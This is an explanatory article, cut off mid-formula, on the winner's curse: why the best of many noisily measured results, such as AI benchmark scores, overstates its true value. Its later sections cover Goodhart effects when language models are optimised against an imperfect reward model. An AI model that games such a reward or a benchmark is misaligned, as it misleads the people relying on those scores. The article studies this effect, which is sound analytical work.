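# The winner's curse when the best of many noisily measured research results is selected

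## Why the best of many noisy results is overstated

The winner's curse is a statistical effect in which the best-looking of many results looks better than it really is. It appears when people measure several candidates with some error and keep the one with the highest score, as when a laboratory tries ten training methods for an AI model and reports the best one. The effect appears even if every measurement is unbiased.

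*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three alternatives whose true values are all zero. An analyst measures each of them once. The errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so no measurement tends high or low. The analyst then picks the alternative with the highest score. That score averages 0.85, which is all error because the true value is zero. The overstatement is proportional to the noise. If a benchmark score has a standard deviation of two points from one run to the next, the highest-scoring of three equally good methods, each run once, will on average look 1.7 points better than it is.

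### How unbiased scores give a biased maximum

Suppose two alternatives are equally good, and each one's score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, independently of the other. The analyst picks the alternative with the higher score. At least one score is too high in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the winner's score is one point too high 75% of the time. It is one point too low the other 25% of the time, when both scores are too low. On average, the winner's score is half a point too high.

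"Unbiased" describes the score of a candidate named in advance. Over many repetitions of the earlier comparison, each of the three worthless alternatives has an average error of zero. Its error averages +0.85 in the third of repetitions where it wins and about −0.42 in the two thirds where it loses. These errors cancel exactly over all the repetitions, but a reader who sees only winning scores doesn't see the losing scores that would balance them.

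Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints these examples and adds a short general proof. Write X for a score and μ for a true value. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate that is truly best. Then

X_w − μ_w ≥ X_w − μ_b ≥ X_b − μ_b.

The left-hand step holds because no true value exceeds μ_b, and the right-hand step because no score exceeds X_w. Averaged over the noise, the last term is zero, since b is the same candidate however the measurements turn out and its score is unbiased. The error in the winner's score therefore averages at least zero. The errors need not be normal, independent or equal in variance.

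The error shrinks towards zero when the truly best candidate is so far ahead that it nearly always wins. Smith and Winkler tested this by spacing three true values evenly, but a mistake in their simulation made the effect look much too small. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right numbers. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbours, the analyst picks the truly best candidate 73% of the time, and the chosen candidate's score is still 0.54 too high on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. With a gap of two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best candidate 92% of the time and the average error falls to 0.21.

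Errors that all candidates share also weaken the effect. In the example with two alternatives, suppose both scores always err in the same direction. The winner's score is then too high half the time and too low half the time, so the errors average to zero. Similarly, an unusually easy set of test questions that raises every method's score by three points cannot affect which method wins.

The winner's curse is a special case of regression to the mean. Anything that scores far from its group's average on one noisy measurement tends to score closer to the average on the next, because an extreme score is usually partly due to an extreme error. Suppose true differences and noise contribute equally to the variance of a group of scores, and both follow the normal distribution. A method that scores ten points above the group's average is then, on average, truly only five points above it, and will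 on average score five points above it on a fresh test. Statisticians call the share of the variance that comes from true differences the reliability of the scores, which here is one half. Regression also happens at the bottom of the ranking, where the worst method is on average better than its score. The effect at the top has its own name because people report the top result.

### Overstatement and regret

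The rest of the subject needs four terms.

- **True value:** what a candidate would score on average over unlimited fresh measurements.
- **Noise:** the difference between a measured score and the true value, which averages zero except where the text says otherwise.
- **Overstatement:** the winner's reported score minus the winner's own true value.
- **Regret:** the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the candidate that won.

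The invented scores below show why overstatement and regret need separate names. Method A has a true accuracy of 70% and method B has a true accuracy of 68%, and a team compares them three times.

| Occasion | A's score (true value 70) | B's score (true value 68) | Winner | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 69 | A | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 67 | 68 | B | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 71 | 74 | B | 6 | 2 |

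On occasion 1 the team chooses the right method but overstates its accuracy by five points. On occasion 2 it chooses the wrong method but reports that method's accuracy correctly. Overstatement matters to someone who wants to know how well the chosen method will perform, while regret measures how much accuracy was lost by choosing it instead of the best one.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study experiments after which a decision-maker deploys the best-performing treatment. They relate overstatement to regret through a third quantity, the winner's score minus the true value of the best candidate. Overstatement minus this gap always equals regret. On occasion 3, the gap is 74 − 70 = 4, so regret is 6 − 4 = 2. They also show that the gap cannot be negative on average, because the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages (an instance of Jensen's inequality).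 Average overstatement is therefore at least as large as average regret.

Regret depends only on which candidate the team picks. If the team subtracted five points from both scores every time, it would publish lower numbers but pick the same methods. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad decision.

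That reassurance is weaker when some candidates have much noisier scores than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online post by Luke Muehlhauser, describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. One box has a nearly exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but large random errors put their labels anywhere from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins. The label overstates the contents by 15, and the choice also loses about 5 coins compared with taking the accurately labeled box.

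The literature uses other names for these quantities. Smith and Winkler call the average overstatement "expected disappointment", Berman and colleagues write of the "selective" winner's curse, and Ben-Haim, confusingly, writes of "regret".

### From oil leases to research papers

The idea comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won virtually everything it bid on at one sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and the bill strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in its research department, tells the story in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*. Management asked the researchers for a remedy, and in 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their analysis in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, where the phrase "winner's curse" first appeared. They reasoned that every company must estimate how much oil lies under a tract, some estimates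 will be too high, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. A firm's estimates can therefore be right on average across all the tracts it bids on but too high for the tracts it wins. The mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* supported this hypothesis and extended it well beyond oil.

Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) reviews experiments that reproduced the effect with jars of coins and other small objects. Bazerman and Samuelson had business students bid in 48 auctions, each for a jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the winning bid averaged $10.01.

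A bidder in an auction can bid well below their estimate of the item's value. Capen advised bidding about 30% of the estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Thaler notes that the curse cannot occur if all bidders reason correctly, so its presence in a market is a sign that somebody has made a mistake. Such mistakes are easy to make. In one set of experiments he describes, people bid more aggressively as the number of rivals grew, when they should have become more cautious. A researcher who measures 74%, however, has no separate bid to lower, and the honest course is to report 74%. If that was the highest of many scores, the reported figure will be too high on average, even though everyone behaved sensibly.

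Thaler also distinguishes two ways in which a winner can be "cursed". The winning bid may exceed the tract's value, so that the firm loses money, or the tract may be worth less than the firm's experts estimated. Overstatement corresponds to the second, milder version, since a new method can be a real improvement and still fall short of its published score. The oil companies all estimate the value of the same tract, whereas research methods usually differ in true value. A high score is therefore some evidence of a better method, and picking the top one usually brings a real gain along with the error.

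Harrison and March extended the idea beyond auctions in 1984. They called the gap between what decision-makers expect and what they get "postdecision surprise" and showed, in Thaler's account, that it will arise for any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler's example is a university department hiring a new professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it will hire, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations. Smith and Winkler named this version the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. They thought their field, decision analysis, understood it poorly, and they proposed a Bayesian correction. Gelman and two co-authors published an overlapping analysis a year later without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work.

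Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli (2008), in *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science*, applied the auction idea to scientific journals. They argue that the average of many studies of one question gives a reasonable estimate of the truth, but that journals may prefer the most spectacular results. An oil company that overestimates a tract bears the loss itself, while a journal that prints an exaggerated finding may suffer little. Those "cursed" are the people who rely on the paper, including other scientists, physicians and their patients, and funding agencies.

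Young and colleagues cite a check of the 49 most-cited papers on medical treatments in prominent journals between 1990 and 2004. By 2005, later work had contradicted the results, or found the effects exaggerated, in a quarter of the randomised trials and five of the six non-randomised studies. These figures fit the theory, but selection among papers may not explain all of them. In a non-randomised study, the treated patients may differ from the others from the start, which can produce a false effect without any such selection. Young and colleagues also note that economists still dispute how far the winner's curse operates in real markets, and they leave open whether senior scientists discount a high-profile paper the way experienced traders discount a price.

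### Fraud, leakage and gaming

The winner's curse can make a celebrated result shrink when it is checked again without any misconduct, though people often suspect misconduct and are sometimes right. Smith and Winkler attribute the curse to selection itself and expect disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased.

Fraud, leakage and gaming can each inflate the score of a single system, even if nobody compares it with another. In fraud, the paper reports a different number from the one the experiment produced. In leakage, test questions end up in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce answers it would otherwise have to work out. In gaming, developers deliberately tune a system to do well on a particular test without making it better at the task the test represents. Selection, by contrast, inflates scores only when someone chooses among several candidates. With one candidate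 and unbiased noise, the average overstatement is zero.

The best result is too high on average even when every result is reported, although a reader who can see the others has a better chance of working out by how much. The bias also arises when one party does the measuring and another does the selecting, as when ten laboratories each run one careful experiment and a newspaper reports the most impressive result. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) point out in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that the same bias arises within a single project when developers score several models on one shared validation set, the data set aside for choosing among them, and keep the best.

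Several causes can inflate the same score. For example, a model trained on some of the test questions may also have the luckiest score of twenty candidates. If its score falls on new questions, the drop alone does not show how much of the inflation came from training on the test questions and how much came from luck.

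## How the overstatement grows with the number of competitors

With three equally good candidates, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. In the table that Ben-Haim reprints from Smith and Winkler, the figure rises to 1.03 with four candidates and 1.54 with ten. It keeps rising without limit as candidates are added, but more and more slowly.

Real competitors, however, are rarely equally good. A larger field then produces a better winner, but one that falls further short of its estimate, as in Thaler's example of hiring a professor. The normal model below separates these two effects.

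### The expected normal maximum

Let κₙ (kappa) be the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If n candidates are equally good and each has independent normal noise with standard deviation e, the winner's score is on average e·κₙ too high. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for every position in a sorted normal sample. For the largest value it reduces to

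κₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where the integral runs over all x, φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. The product φ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ describes one particular draw landing at x while the other n − 1 land below it. The factor n is there because any of the draws may turn out to be the largest.

Nobody has found a closed formula for general n. Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, lists exact values for up to five draws, including 1/√π ≈ 0.56 for two and 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 for three. For larger samples, people use tables or numerical integration. Harter (1961) traces the tables back to Tippett, who in 1925 published the distribution of the largest draw for samples of up to 1,000. The approximation (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and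 probability density function*, is within 1% of the exact value for every n in the table below.

Many texts use √(2 ln n) instead, which is simpler but always too high.

| n | κₙ | √(2 ln n) | √(2 ln n) too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online comparison of a dozen methods, describes √(2 ln n) as "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". Large samples help less than one might expect. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, works through a case with 2,981 candidates, where the exact value is 3.54 and the shortcut gives 4.00. The cause is the next term in the expansion of κₙ, which *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives as

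−(ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln n), with γ ≈ 0.577.

At n = 100, this term lowers the √(2 ln n) estimate by 0.48 to 2.56, close to the true value of 2.51. The term shrinks so slowly that √(2 ln n) is still about 0.4 too high for a million candidates. That formula is useful for seeing how the maximum grows, but it gives a poor estimate of how much to subtract from a published score.

### When the candidates really differ

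Suppose each candidate's true value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the spread of true values. Measurement then adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation e. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation √(s² + e²), so the winner's score averages

m + √(s² + e²)·κₙ.

How much of that lead is real? By regression to the mean, the real part of any candidate's lead is on average a fraction equal to the reliability, s²/(s² + e²). Winning does not change the fraction. The rivals' scores contain no information about this candidate's true value, so someone who already knows its score learns nothing more about its quality from the fact that it beat them. Multiplying the lead by the reliability gives the winner's average true value,

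m + s²/√(s² + e²)·κₙ,

and subtracting this from the winner's average score gives the average overstatement,

e²/√(s² + e²)·κₙ.

When s = 0, the overstatement is e·κₙ, the same as for equally good candidates, and it falls as s rises. De la Pena and colleagues prove a related result: when the candidates' true values are fixed, differences between them can only reduce the selection bias compared with equal true values.

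The number of competitors enters all three formulas only through κₙ. More competitors therefore raise the winner's true lead and its overstatement together, in the same proportion. The overstated share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

e²/(s² + e²),

whether three candidates compete or a thousand. A big search does not make the winner's lead any less real in proportion, and on average it finds something better than a small search would.

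### A worked example

If s = e = 1 percentage point and n = 100, the winner's score is on average √2 × 2.51 = 3.5 points above the average candidate. Its true value is on average 1.8 points above, and the other 1.8 points are overstatement (the parts add up before rounding). The candidate with the highest true value is on average 2.5 points above the mean, so choosing by noisy scores also leads to an average regret of 0.7 points.

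Papers usually compare a new method with the previous best method, not with the average of the candidates the laboratory tried. If the average candidate is as good as the previous best, a winner with a reported gain of 3.5 points has a true gain of 1.8 on average. But a laboratory with a well-tuned method may find that most of its new ideas are worse. If the average candidate is 2 points below the previous best, whose accuracy many earlier tests have established, the winner's reported gain is 1.5 points on average and its true gain is −0.2. The overstatement is still 1.8 points, which is now more than the reported gain.

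| Candidates | Reported gain, average candidate equals previous best | True gain | Reported gain, average candidate 2 points worse | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

With the harder baseline, the laboratory would have to try about 260 candidates before the average winner matched the old method. By the same arithmetic, if the previous best is d points better than the average candidate, a winner is likely to be a real improvement only if its reported gain exceeds d·e²/s², which here is 2 points. The number of candidates affects how often a gain of that size turns up, but it gives no further information about whether the improvement is real once the score, m, s and e are known. Readers rarely know m, because the paper leaves out the failed ideas, and the number of candidates then helps them judge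 how far above the average the winner probably is.

### Layers of selection

When the best result is selected in stages, n is the number of original candidates. If a laboratory tries ten variants and reports the best, κₙ is 1.54. If ten laboratories each do this on the same benchmark and readers notice only the top result, the winner is the best of 100 candidates and κₙ is 2.51. If an editor then picks the most striking of ten such winners, all with similar noise and similar true differences, n is 1,000 and κₙ is 3.24. With s = e = 1, the overstatement rises from 1.1 points to 1.8 and then to 2.3. The winning team may see only its own ten variants and so believe that the overstatement is 1.1 points.

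A laboratory often has more competing results than ideas, because it can test each idea in several ways. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) lists random seeds, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), preprocessing and the choice of metric as separate paths to a result. With about a thousand independent paths, a result that would arise by chance only once in a thousand tries would not be surprising.

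Seeds differ from ideas in one important way. A random seed fixes the arbitrary starting conditions of a training run, so changing it adds another draw of noise but little or no true difference. The constant share of e²/(s² + e²) assumes that each new competitor has a true value of its own. A laboratory with a budget of 100 runs, and with s = e = 1 point, could spend them in three ways:

- It tries 100 methods once each. The winner's true lead over the average method is 1.8 points and its overstatement is 1.8.
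- It tries ten methods with ten seeds each and reports each method by its best seed. The winner's true lead falls to about 1.3 points and its overstatement rises to about 2.0.
- It tries ten methods with ten seeds each and reports each method by its average. The true lead is 1.5 points and the overstatement only 0.15.

Taking the best seed is worse than averaging over seeds, both for choosing a good method and for estimating its score. Trying many methods once each finds a better method than the other two plans, but the laboratory should not publish the score from that search because it is inflated by the selection.

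Selection across laboratories is easier to study because leaderboards publish every entry. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which 173 AI models had scores. Two models tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew tasks from the set and ranked the models again, and from this they estimated that the top score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement.

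Treating the 173 models as equally good and independently tested would have given a much larger figure. A model with 79.2% accuracy on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points from the choice of tasks alone, and multiplying that by κₙ for 173 models, about 2.7, gives 4.9 points. The estimate is only a fifth of that because most of the models had little chance of ranking first and all of them were tested on the same tasks. It may still be slightly low. In a simulation that Xu and colleagues calibrated to the same leaderboard, the winner's score was 1.4 points too high on average, and their correction removed all but 0.2 points of that.

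Similar candidates also add less to the overstatement than the same number of independent ones. If a laboratory tests 100 variants that fall into ten families of near-copies, and the near-copies make nearly the same errors, the search resembles a competition among ten. Biau shows that the upward shift depends on how much the candidates' errors differ from one another, and that the number of candidates alone can be misleading. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* notes that independent errors are asymptotically the worst case for normal noise of a given size. Biau also points out that automated systems, including AI agents that run analyses on their own, make it easy to explore many more options, so very large searches are becoming more plausible.

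In his example, each of the 2,981 candidates is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity with a standard deviation of 0.100. The highest estimate is on average 0.354 too high, and it varies between complete searches with a standard deviation of only 0.033. Two laboratories that each collect their own data and search all the options will therefore report similar numbers that are both too high, and their agreement would look like a successful replication. The chance that they pick the same option is only one in 2,981.

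Competitors are hardest to count at the publication layer. Young and colleagues argued that journals prefer spectacular results, but a reader cannot see how many unspectacular ones the published paper displaced. A rough guess is often good enough. Someone who assumes 100 competitors when there were 1,000 uses a κₙ of 2.51 instead of 3.24, and the true overstatement is 29% larger than they think. A mistake about the noise matters more. With s = 1, doubling e from 1 point to 2 multiplies the overstatement by 2.5.

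### Unequal noise

So far we have assumed that every candidate's result is equally noisy. In practice the noise can differ, because one team may test its method on 900 questions and another on 100, or one may average five training runs while another does only one.

Suppose two methods both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the first is tested on 900 questions and the second on a different 100. Their scores have standard deviations of about 1.3 and 4 points. Each method wins half the time, and the winning score is on average 0.3 points too high when the first wins and 3.0 points too high when the second wins. The average over both cases is 1.7 points, which matches the general formula for two equally good candidates with independent normal noise, √((e₁² + e₂²)/2π), where e₁ and e₂ are the standard deviations of their scores.

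In a larger field, a badly measured candidate also wins more often than equally good candidates that are measured well. If nine equally good methods are each tested on their own 900 questions and a tenth, just as good, is tested on only 100, the tenth wins nearly a third of the time instead of a tenth. It also comes last unusually often, but a report of only the best result doesn't show that. Lists of record scores therefore tend to include too many results from small tests.

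The bias can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose true accuracies vary between methods with a standard deviation of 2 points. A method that scores 5 points above average on 100 questions has an expected true accuracy only 1 point above average, while one that scores 2 points above average on 900 questions has an expected true accuracy 1.4 points above. Ranking the two by raw score therefore picks the method that is probably worse.

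### Shared test items

When teams test their methods on the same questions, each method's noise is the sum of a part common to all the methods and a part of its own. The common part shifts every score, including the highest, by the same amount, so it cannot affect which method wins. Because it averages zero over many possible tests, it also adds nothing to the average overstatement. Michelen uses the same step to solve a problem about balls thrown into bins.

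When candidates share part of their noise, only each candidate's own noise adds to the overstatement in the normal model, so its standard deviation u replaces e in the formula. In the example with s = e = 1 and 100 candidates, if three quarters of the noise variance is shared, the overstatement drops from 1.8 points to 0.6. The winner's true lead rises from 1.8 points to 2.2, because the shared noise doesn't affect which candidate is chosen. It still affects the published score, which will be too high on an easy test and too low on a hard one, but it cancels out of a comparison with the previous best method if that method takes the same test.

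However, a question may be hard for one model and easy for another, and such differences affect the ranking. How much a shared test helps therefore has to be measured experimentally.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured the effect in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They ran one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in eight configurations by turning three settings on or off: random variation in its answers, five worked examples in the prompt, and step-by-step reasoning. They scored each configuration on every question in four test collections, and did the same with small image and data classifiers on five further collections of candidates. They treated each candidate's average over a full collection as its true value, so they knew which candidate was best and could simulate small tests by drawing questions at random.

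The simulations compared two designs with the same total number of question-and-answer items. In the shared design, all candidates face the same items. In the separate design, the total is divided equally among the candidates, and each gets its own random draw of items. The simulations covered 448 configurations, which varied in the collection, the number of candidates and the item budget (16 to 1,024), with 20,000 simulated selections for each.

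The paper defines "optimism" as the winner's score minus the true value of the best candidate. Adding regret to optimism gives the overstatement. The results below, in percentage points, are for eight configurations of the language model and a budget of 64 items, so each candidate is tested on 64 items in the shared design and eight in the separate one.

| Test collection | Optimism, shared | Optimism, separate | Regret, shared | Regret, separate |
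|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 3.09 | 18.87 | 0.44 | 2.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.09 | 6.87 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.75 | 8.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 1.19 | 13.71 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

On MMLU-Pro, the winner's overstatement is 3.5 points with shared items and 21.4 points with separate ones. Across all budgets and collections, the overstatement with separate items was a median of 4.85 times as large as with shared items. It was smaller with shared items in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to judge.

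The shared design has two advantages: each candidate answers eight times as many questions, which alone cuts the standard deviation of its score by a factor of 2.8, and errors common to all candidates cancel. However, the comparison fixes only the number of distinct questions, and the shared design requires eight times as many answers. It therefore suits cases where questions are scarce and model runs are cheap.

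The evidence on regret is less clear. Shared items gave lower regret on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, but the separate design gave slightly lower regret in six of the nine collections at this budget. With only eight items, a candidate with 95% accuracy gets every one right about two times in three, so many candidates tie at 100% and the normal model describes the choice poorly. A shared test makes the winner's score more believable, but these results do not show that it always leads to a better choice.

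The collection of classifiers included 16 copies of one configuration that differed only in their random seed. Their true accuracies still varied by 2.4 points, so luck explained most, but not quite all, of the best seed's apparent advantage. The simulations cover only noise from the choice of questions, and the researchers never retrained a candidate. Their language model results come from variations on a single model, so the figures may not apply to comparisons between models of very different sizes.

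### Upper limits on the overstatement

The normal model assumes a particular shape for the noise. The main results of Viakhirev and colleagues are upper limits that hold for any shape, provided that the scores are unbiased and their variances are finite. The error in the winner's score cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, so a limit on the average largest error also limits the average overstatement. This limit is c·√V, where V is the sum of the candidates' noise variances and c depends on how their errors are related. The table gives the limit for ten candidates whose variances add up to 10.

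| Errors of the candidates | c | Limit for n = 10, V = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Related in any way | √((n − 1)/n) | 3.00 |
| No two negatively correlated | (n − 1)/n | 2.85 |
| Independent | √((n − 1)/(2n)) | 2.12 |
| Independent with identical distributions | (n − 1)/√(n(2n − 1)) | 2.06 |

Mathematicians already knew the limits in the top and bottom rows. The two in the middle are new, and the researchers checked all their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. All four limits are sharp, meaning some pattern of noise reaches each one. For ten equally good candidates with normal noise of standard deviation one, the overstatement is κ₁₀ = 1.54, and the worst pattern of independent noise makes it only 38% larger. For 50 candidates the limit is more than twice the normal value, so the bounds are of little use for large searches.

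With independent noise, the overstatement can reach its maximum only when some candidates are measured much more noisily than others. For two equally good candidates, this happens when one is measured without noise and the other is equally likely to be measured one point too high or one point too low. The higher of the two results is then one point too high half the time and exactly right the other half, so it overstates by half a point on average. With more candidates, the worst case again has one without noise, while the others have rarer and larger upward errors. Noise was much more even in the experiment, where the noisiest candidate in each collection had at most 1.81 times the item variance of the least noisy.

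Positively correlated errors have a higher limit than independent ones, even though shared items produced less optimism in the experiment. This is because the limit describes the worst possible pattern of errors for a given total variance. Errors common to all candidates add to that total but cancel when the candidates are compared, so the overstatement on a typical shared test is far below the limit. The average largest error was a median of 75% of the limit with separate items and 37% with shared items. On MMLU-Pro with 64 shared items, the limit is 14.9 points and the actual overstatement is 3.5. A reader can calculate the limit from the noise variances and the test design without rerunning any model, but it bounds the worst case and is a poor estimate of the typical overstatement.

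Viakhirev and colleagues also tested how well a normal model with the same variances and correlations as the real scores predicts the optimism. The median ratio of real to predicted optimism was 0.60 with a budget of 16 items and 0.96 with 1,024. The model is least accurate on short, easy tests because a score cannot exceed 100%. In three collections where every candidate's accuracy was above 95% and each candidate was tested on its own eight items, the model predicted about 8 points of optimism, but the actual figure was 2.1 to 2.4. In 24 of 444 configurations, the model underestimated the optimism, which was up to 1.5 times the prediction.

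## How heavy tails change what the winner tells us

In the normal model, the same share of every lead is real, so a reader should discount a 10-point lead and a 2-point lead by the same proportion. This is a special property of the normal distribution. If the noise or the true gains occasionally take extreme values, the right discount changes with the size of the lead. For very large leads, it can approach 100% if the extreme values come from the noise, or zero if they come from the true gains.

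A distribution has light tails if extreme values become rare very fast. A normal draw lies more than three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 draws, and more than six about once in a billion. With heavy tails, the chance of an extreme value falls only as a power of its size. In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−α) for any x above 1. With α = 3, doubling x makes that chance only eight times smaller, however large x already is. A smaller index means a heavier tail. The Student-t distribution resembles the normal curve in the middle but has power-law tails, and its tail index equals its degrees of freedom.

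### How fast the largest draw grows

Among n draws, about one will exceed the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. For Pareto draws, setting x^(−α) = 1/n gives x = n^(1/α). For normal draws, the level grows like √(2 ln n).

| n | Normal, √(2 ln n) | Pareto, α = 3 | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 10 | 32 |

Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 10 raises the normal figure by 73%, but multiplies the Pareto figures by 4.6 for α = 3 and by 10 for α = 2. These formulas show growth rather than exact averages. The average largest Pareto draw is about 1.35 times the figure shown for α = 3 and 1.77 times the figure shown for α = 2.

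The largest heavy-tailed draw also varies much more from one search to the next. With α = 3 and 1,000 draws, it falls between 9 and 15 in only half of searches, and it exceeds 27 in one search in twenty. Two laboratories that ran the same huge search would report nearly the same inflated number in Biau's example, where errors are normal, but with heavy-tailed errors their numbers would usually disagree, so readers would at least have a warning.

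### Which tail is heavier

A candidate's score is V + E, where V is its true value and E is the noise, each measured from its average. The table shows how much of a high score comes from V on average. "Light" means a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and "heavy" means a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 3.

| True values | Noise | Real part of a score of 10 | Real part of a score of 20 |
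|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 5 | 10 |
| Light | Heavy | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Heavy | Light | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Heavy | Heavy | 5, but usually near 0 or near 10 | 10, but usually near 0 or near 20 |

When only the noise is heavy-tailed, an extreme score is almost entirely error. A true value of 10 would be ten standard deviations from the mean, while an error of 10 is just unusual, so error is a much more likely explanation. A candidate that scores 20 is on average slightly worse than one that scores 10, because the higher score is even weaker evidence of quality. When only the true values are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is almost entirely real, because a large true value is then much more likely than a large error.

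When both tails are heavy, the winner is usually either a real breakthrough or a large error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the general principle: if the sum of two independent heavy-tailed draws is large, one extreme draw most likely explains it, and not two fairly large ones. This makes it possible to work out the probability that the winner is real. Suppose that for large x

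P(V > x) ≈ A·x^(−α) and P(E > x) ≈ B·x^(−α),

so that the tails have the same index but possibly different constants A and B. A score above x can arise from a true value of about x or from an error of about x. It could also arise from two moderately large draws, but the chance that both exceed x/2 is proportional to x^(−2α), which becomes negligible as x grows. With α = 3 and A = B = 1, it is 3% of the total at x = 10 and 0.003% at x = 100. Therefore

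P(V + E > x) ≈ (A + B)·x^(−α),

and the probability that a very high score is real is

A/(A + B).

The formula resembles the reliability in the normal model, s²/(s² + e²). If the true values follow the same distribution as the noise but are k times as spread out, then A/B = k^α. With k = 2, the winner is real 89% of the time for α = 3 and 74% of the time for α = 1.5. In the normal model, k = 2 would make 80% of the lead real every time. Taking a fifth off every large lead would therefore give nearly the right answer in the normal model but usually a wrong one in the heavy-tailed model, even though the average share of the lead that is real may be similar in both.

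If the indices differ, the odds that a score of x is real are (A/B)·x^(β−α), where α is now the index of the true values and β is the index of the noise. With A = B, α = 4 and β = 3, the odds are 1 to 10 at a score of 10 and 1 to 100 at a score of 100, so a larger search finds a higher-scoring winner that is less likely to be real. If the indices are swapped, the odds become 10 to 1 and 100 to 1, and a larger search makes the winner more credible.

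Kwa and colleagues reached related results while studying how developers train language models on human feedback. A reward model imperfectly estimates what people want and scores the language model's answers, and training raises those scores. In one version of their analysis, they keep only answers that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, the average true value of the kept answers returns to the average of all answers. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the kept answers rises without limit.

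Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask whether a higher score still indicates a better candidate among those that already score near the top. They show that when true values are bounded and the noise follows a power law, the correlation between score and quality becomes negative among the top scorers.

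When errors have a power-law tail, those that exceed a high level do so by an average amount proportional to that level. With a tail index of 3, for example, errors of at least 10 average 15. Suppose a candidate must score at least 10 to pass. A candidate with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so it scores 15 on average when it passes. A candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 9, and it scores 14.5 on average when it passes. The better candidate passes more often, but among candidates that pass, the worse one tends to rank higher.

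When both the true values and the noise follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and true value among top scorers approaches 1 if the true values have the heavier tail and turns negative if the noise does. The harm may begin only when selection is far stricter than in any realistic search. In one of their examples, the noise has the heavier tail but a standard deviation only 1/256 that of the true values, and selection starts to do harm only when it keeps roughly the top one candidate in four million.

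### When true values have an upper limit

Many true values have an upper limit. For example, no method can answer more than 100% of questions correctly. When quality is limited in this way, the shape of the noise determines what happens as the search includes more results.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works this out for "best-of-N" selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The paper distinguishes three regimes if the noise is independent of quality.

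- **Normal noise:** the winner keeps improving as N grows and approaches the best possible true value.
- **Laplace noise**, whose tails fall exponentially: the winner improves up to a plateau between the average and the best possible value.
- **Student-t noise:** the winner improves at first, then gets worse and finally returns to the average, as if someone had picked it at random.

The regimes depend on how much less likely a slightly larger error is than a slightly smaller one. If p(t) is the density of the noise at t, then

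ψ(t) = −d ln p(t)/dt

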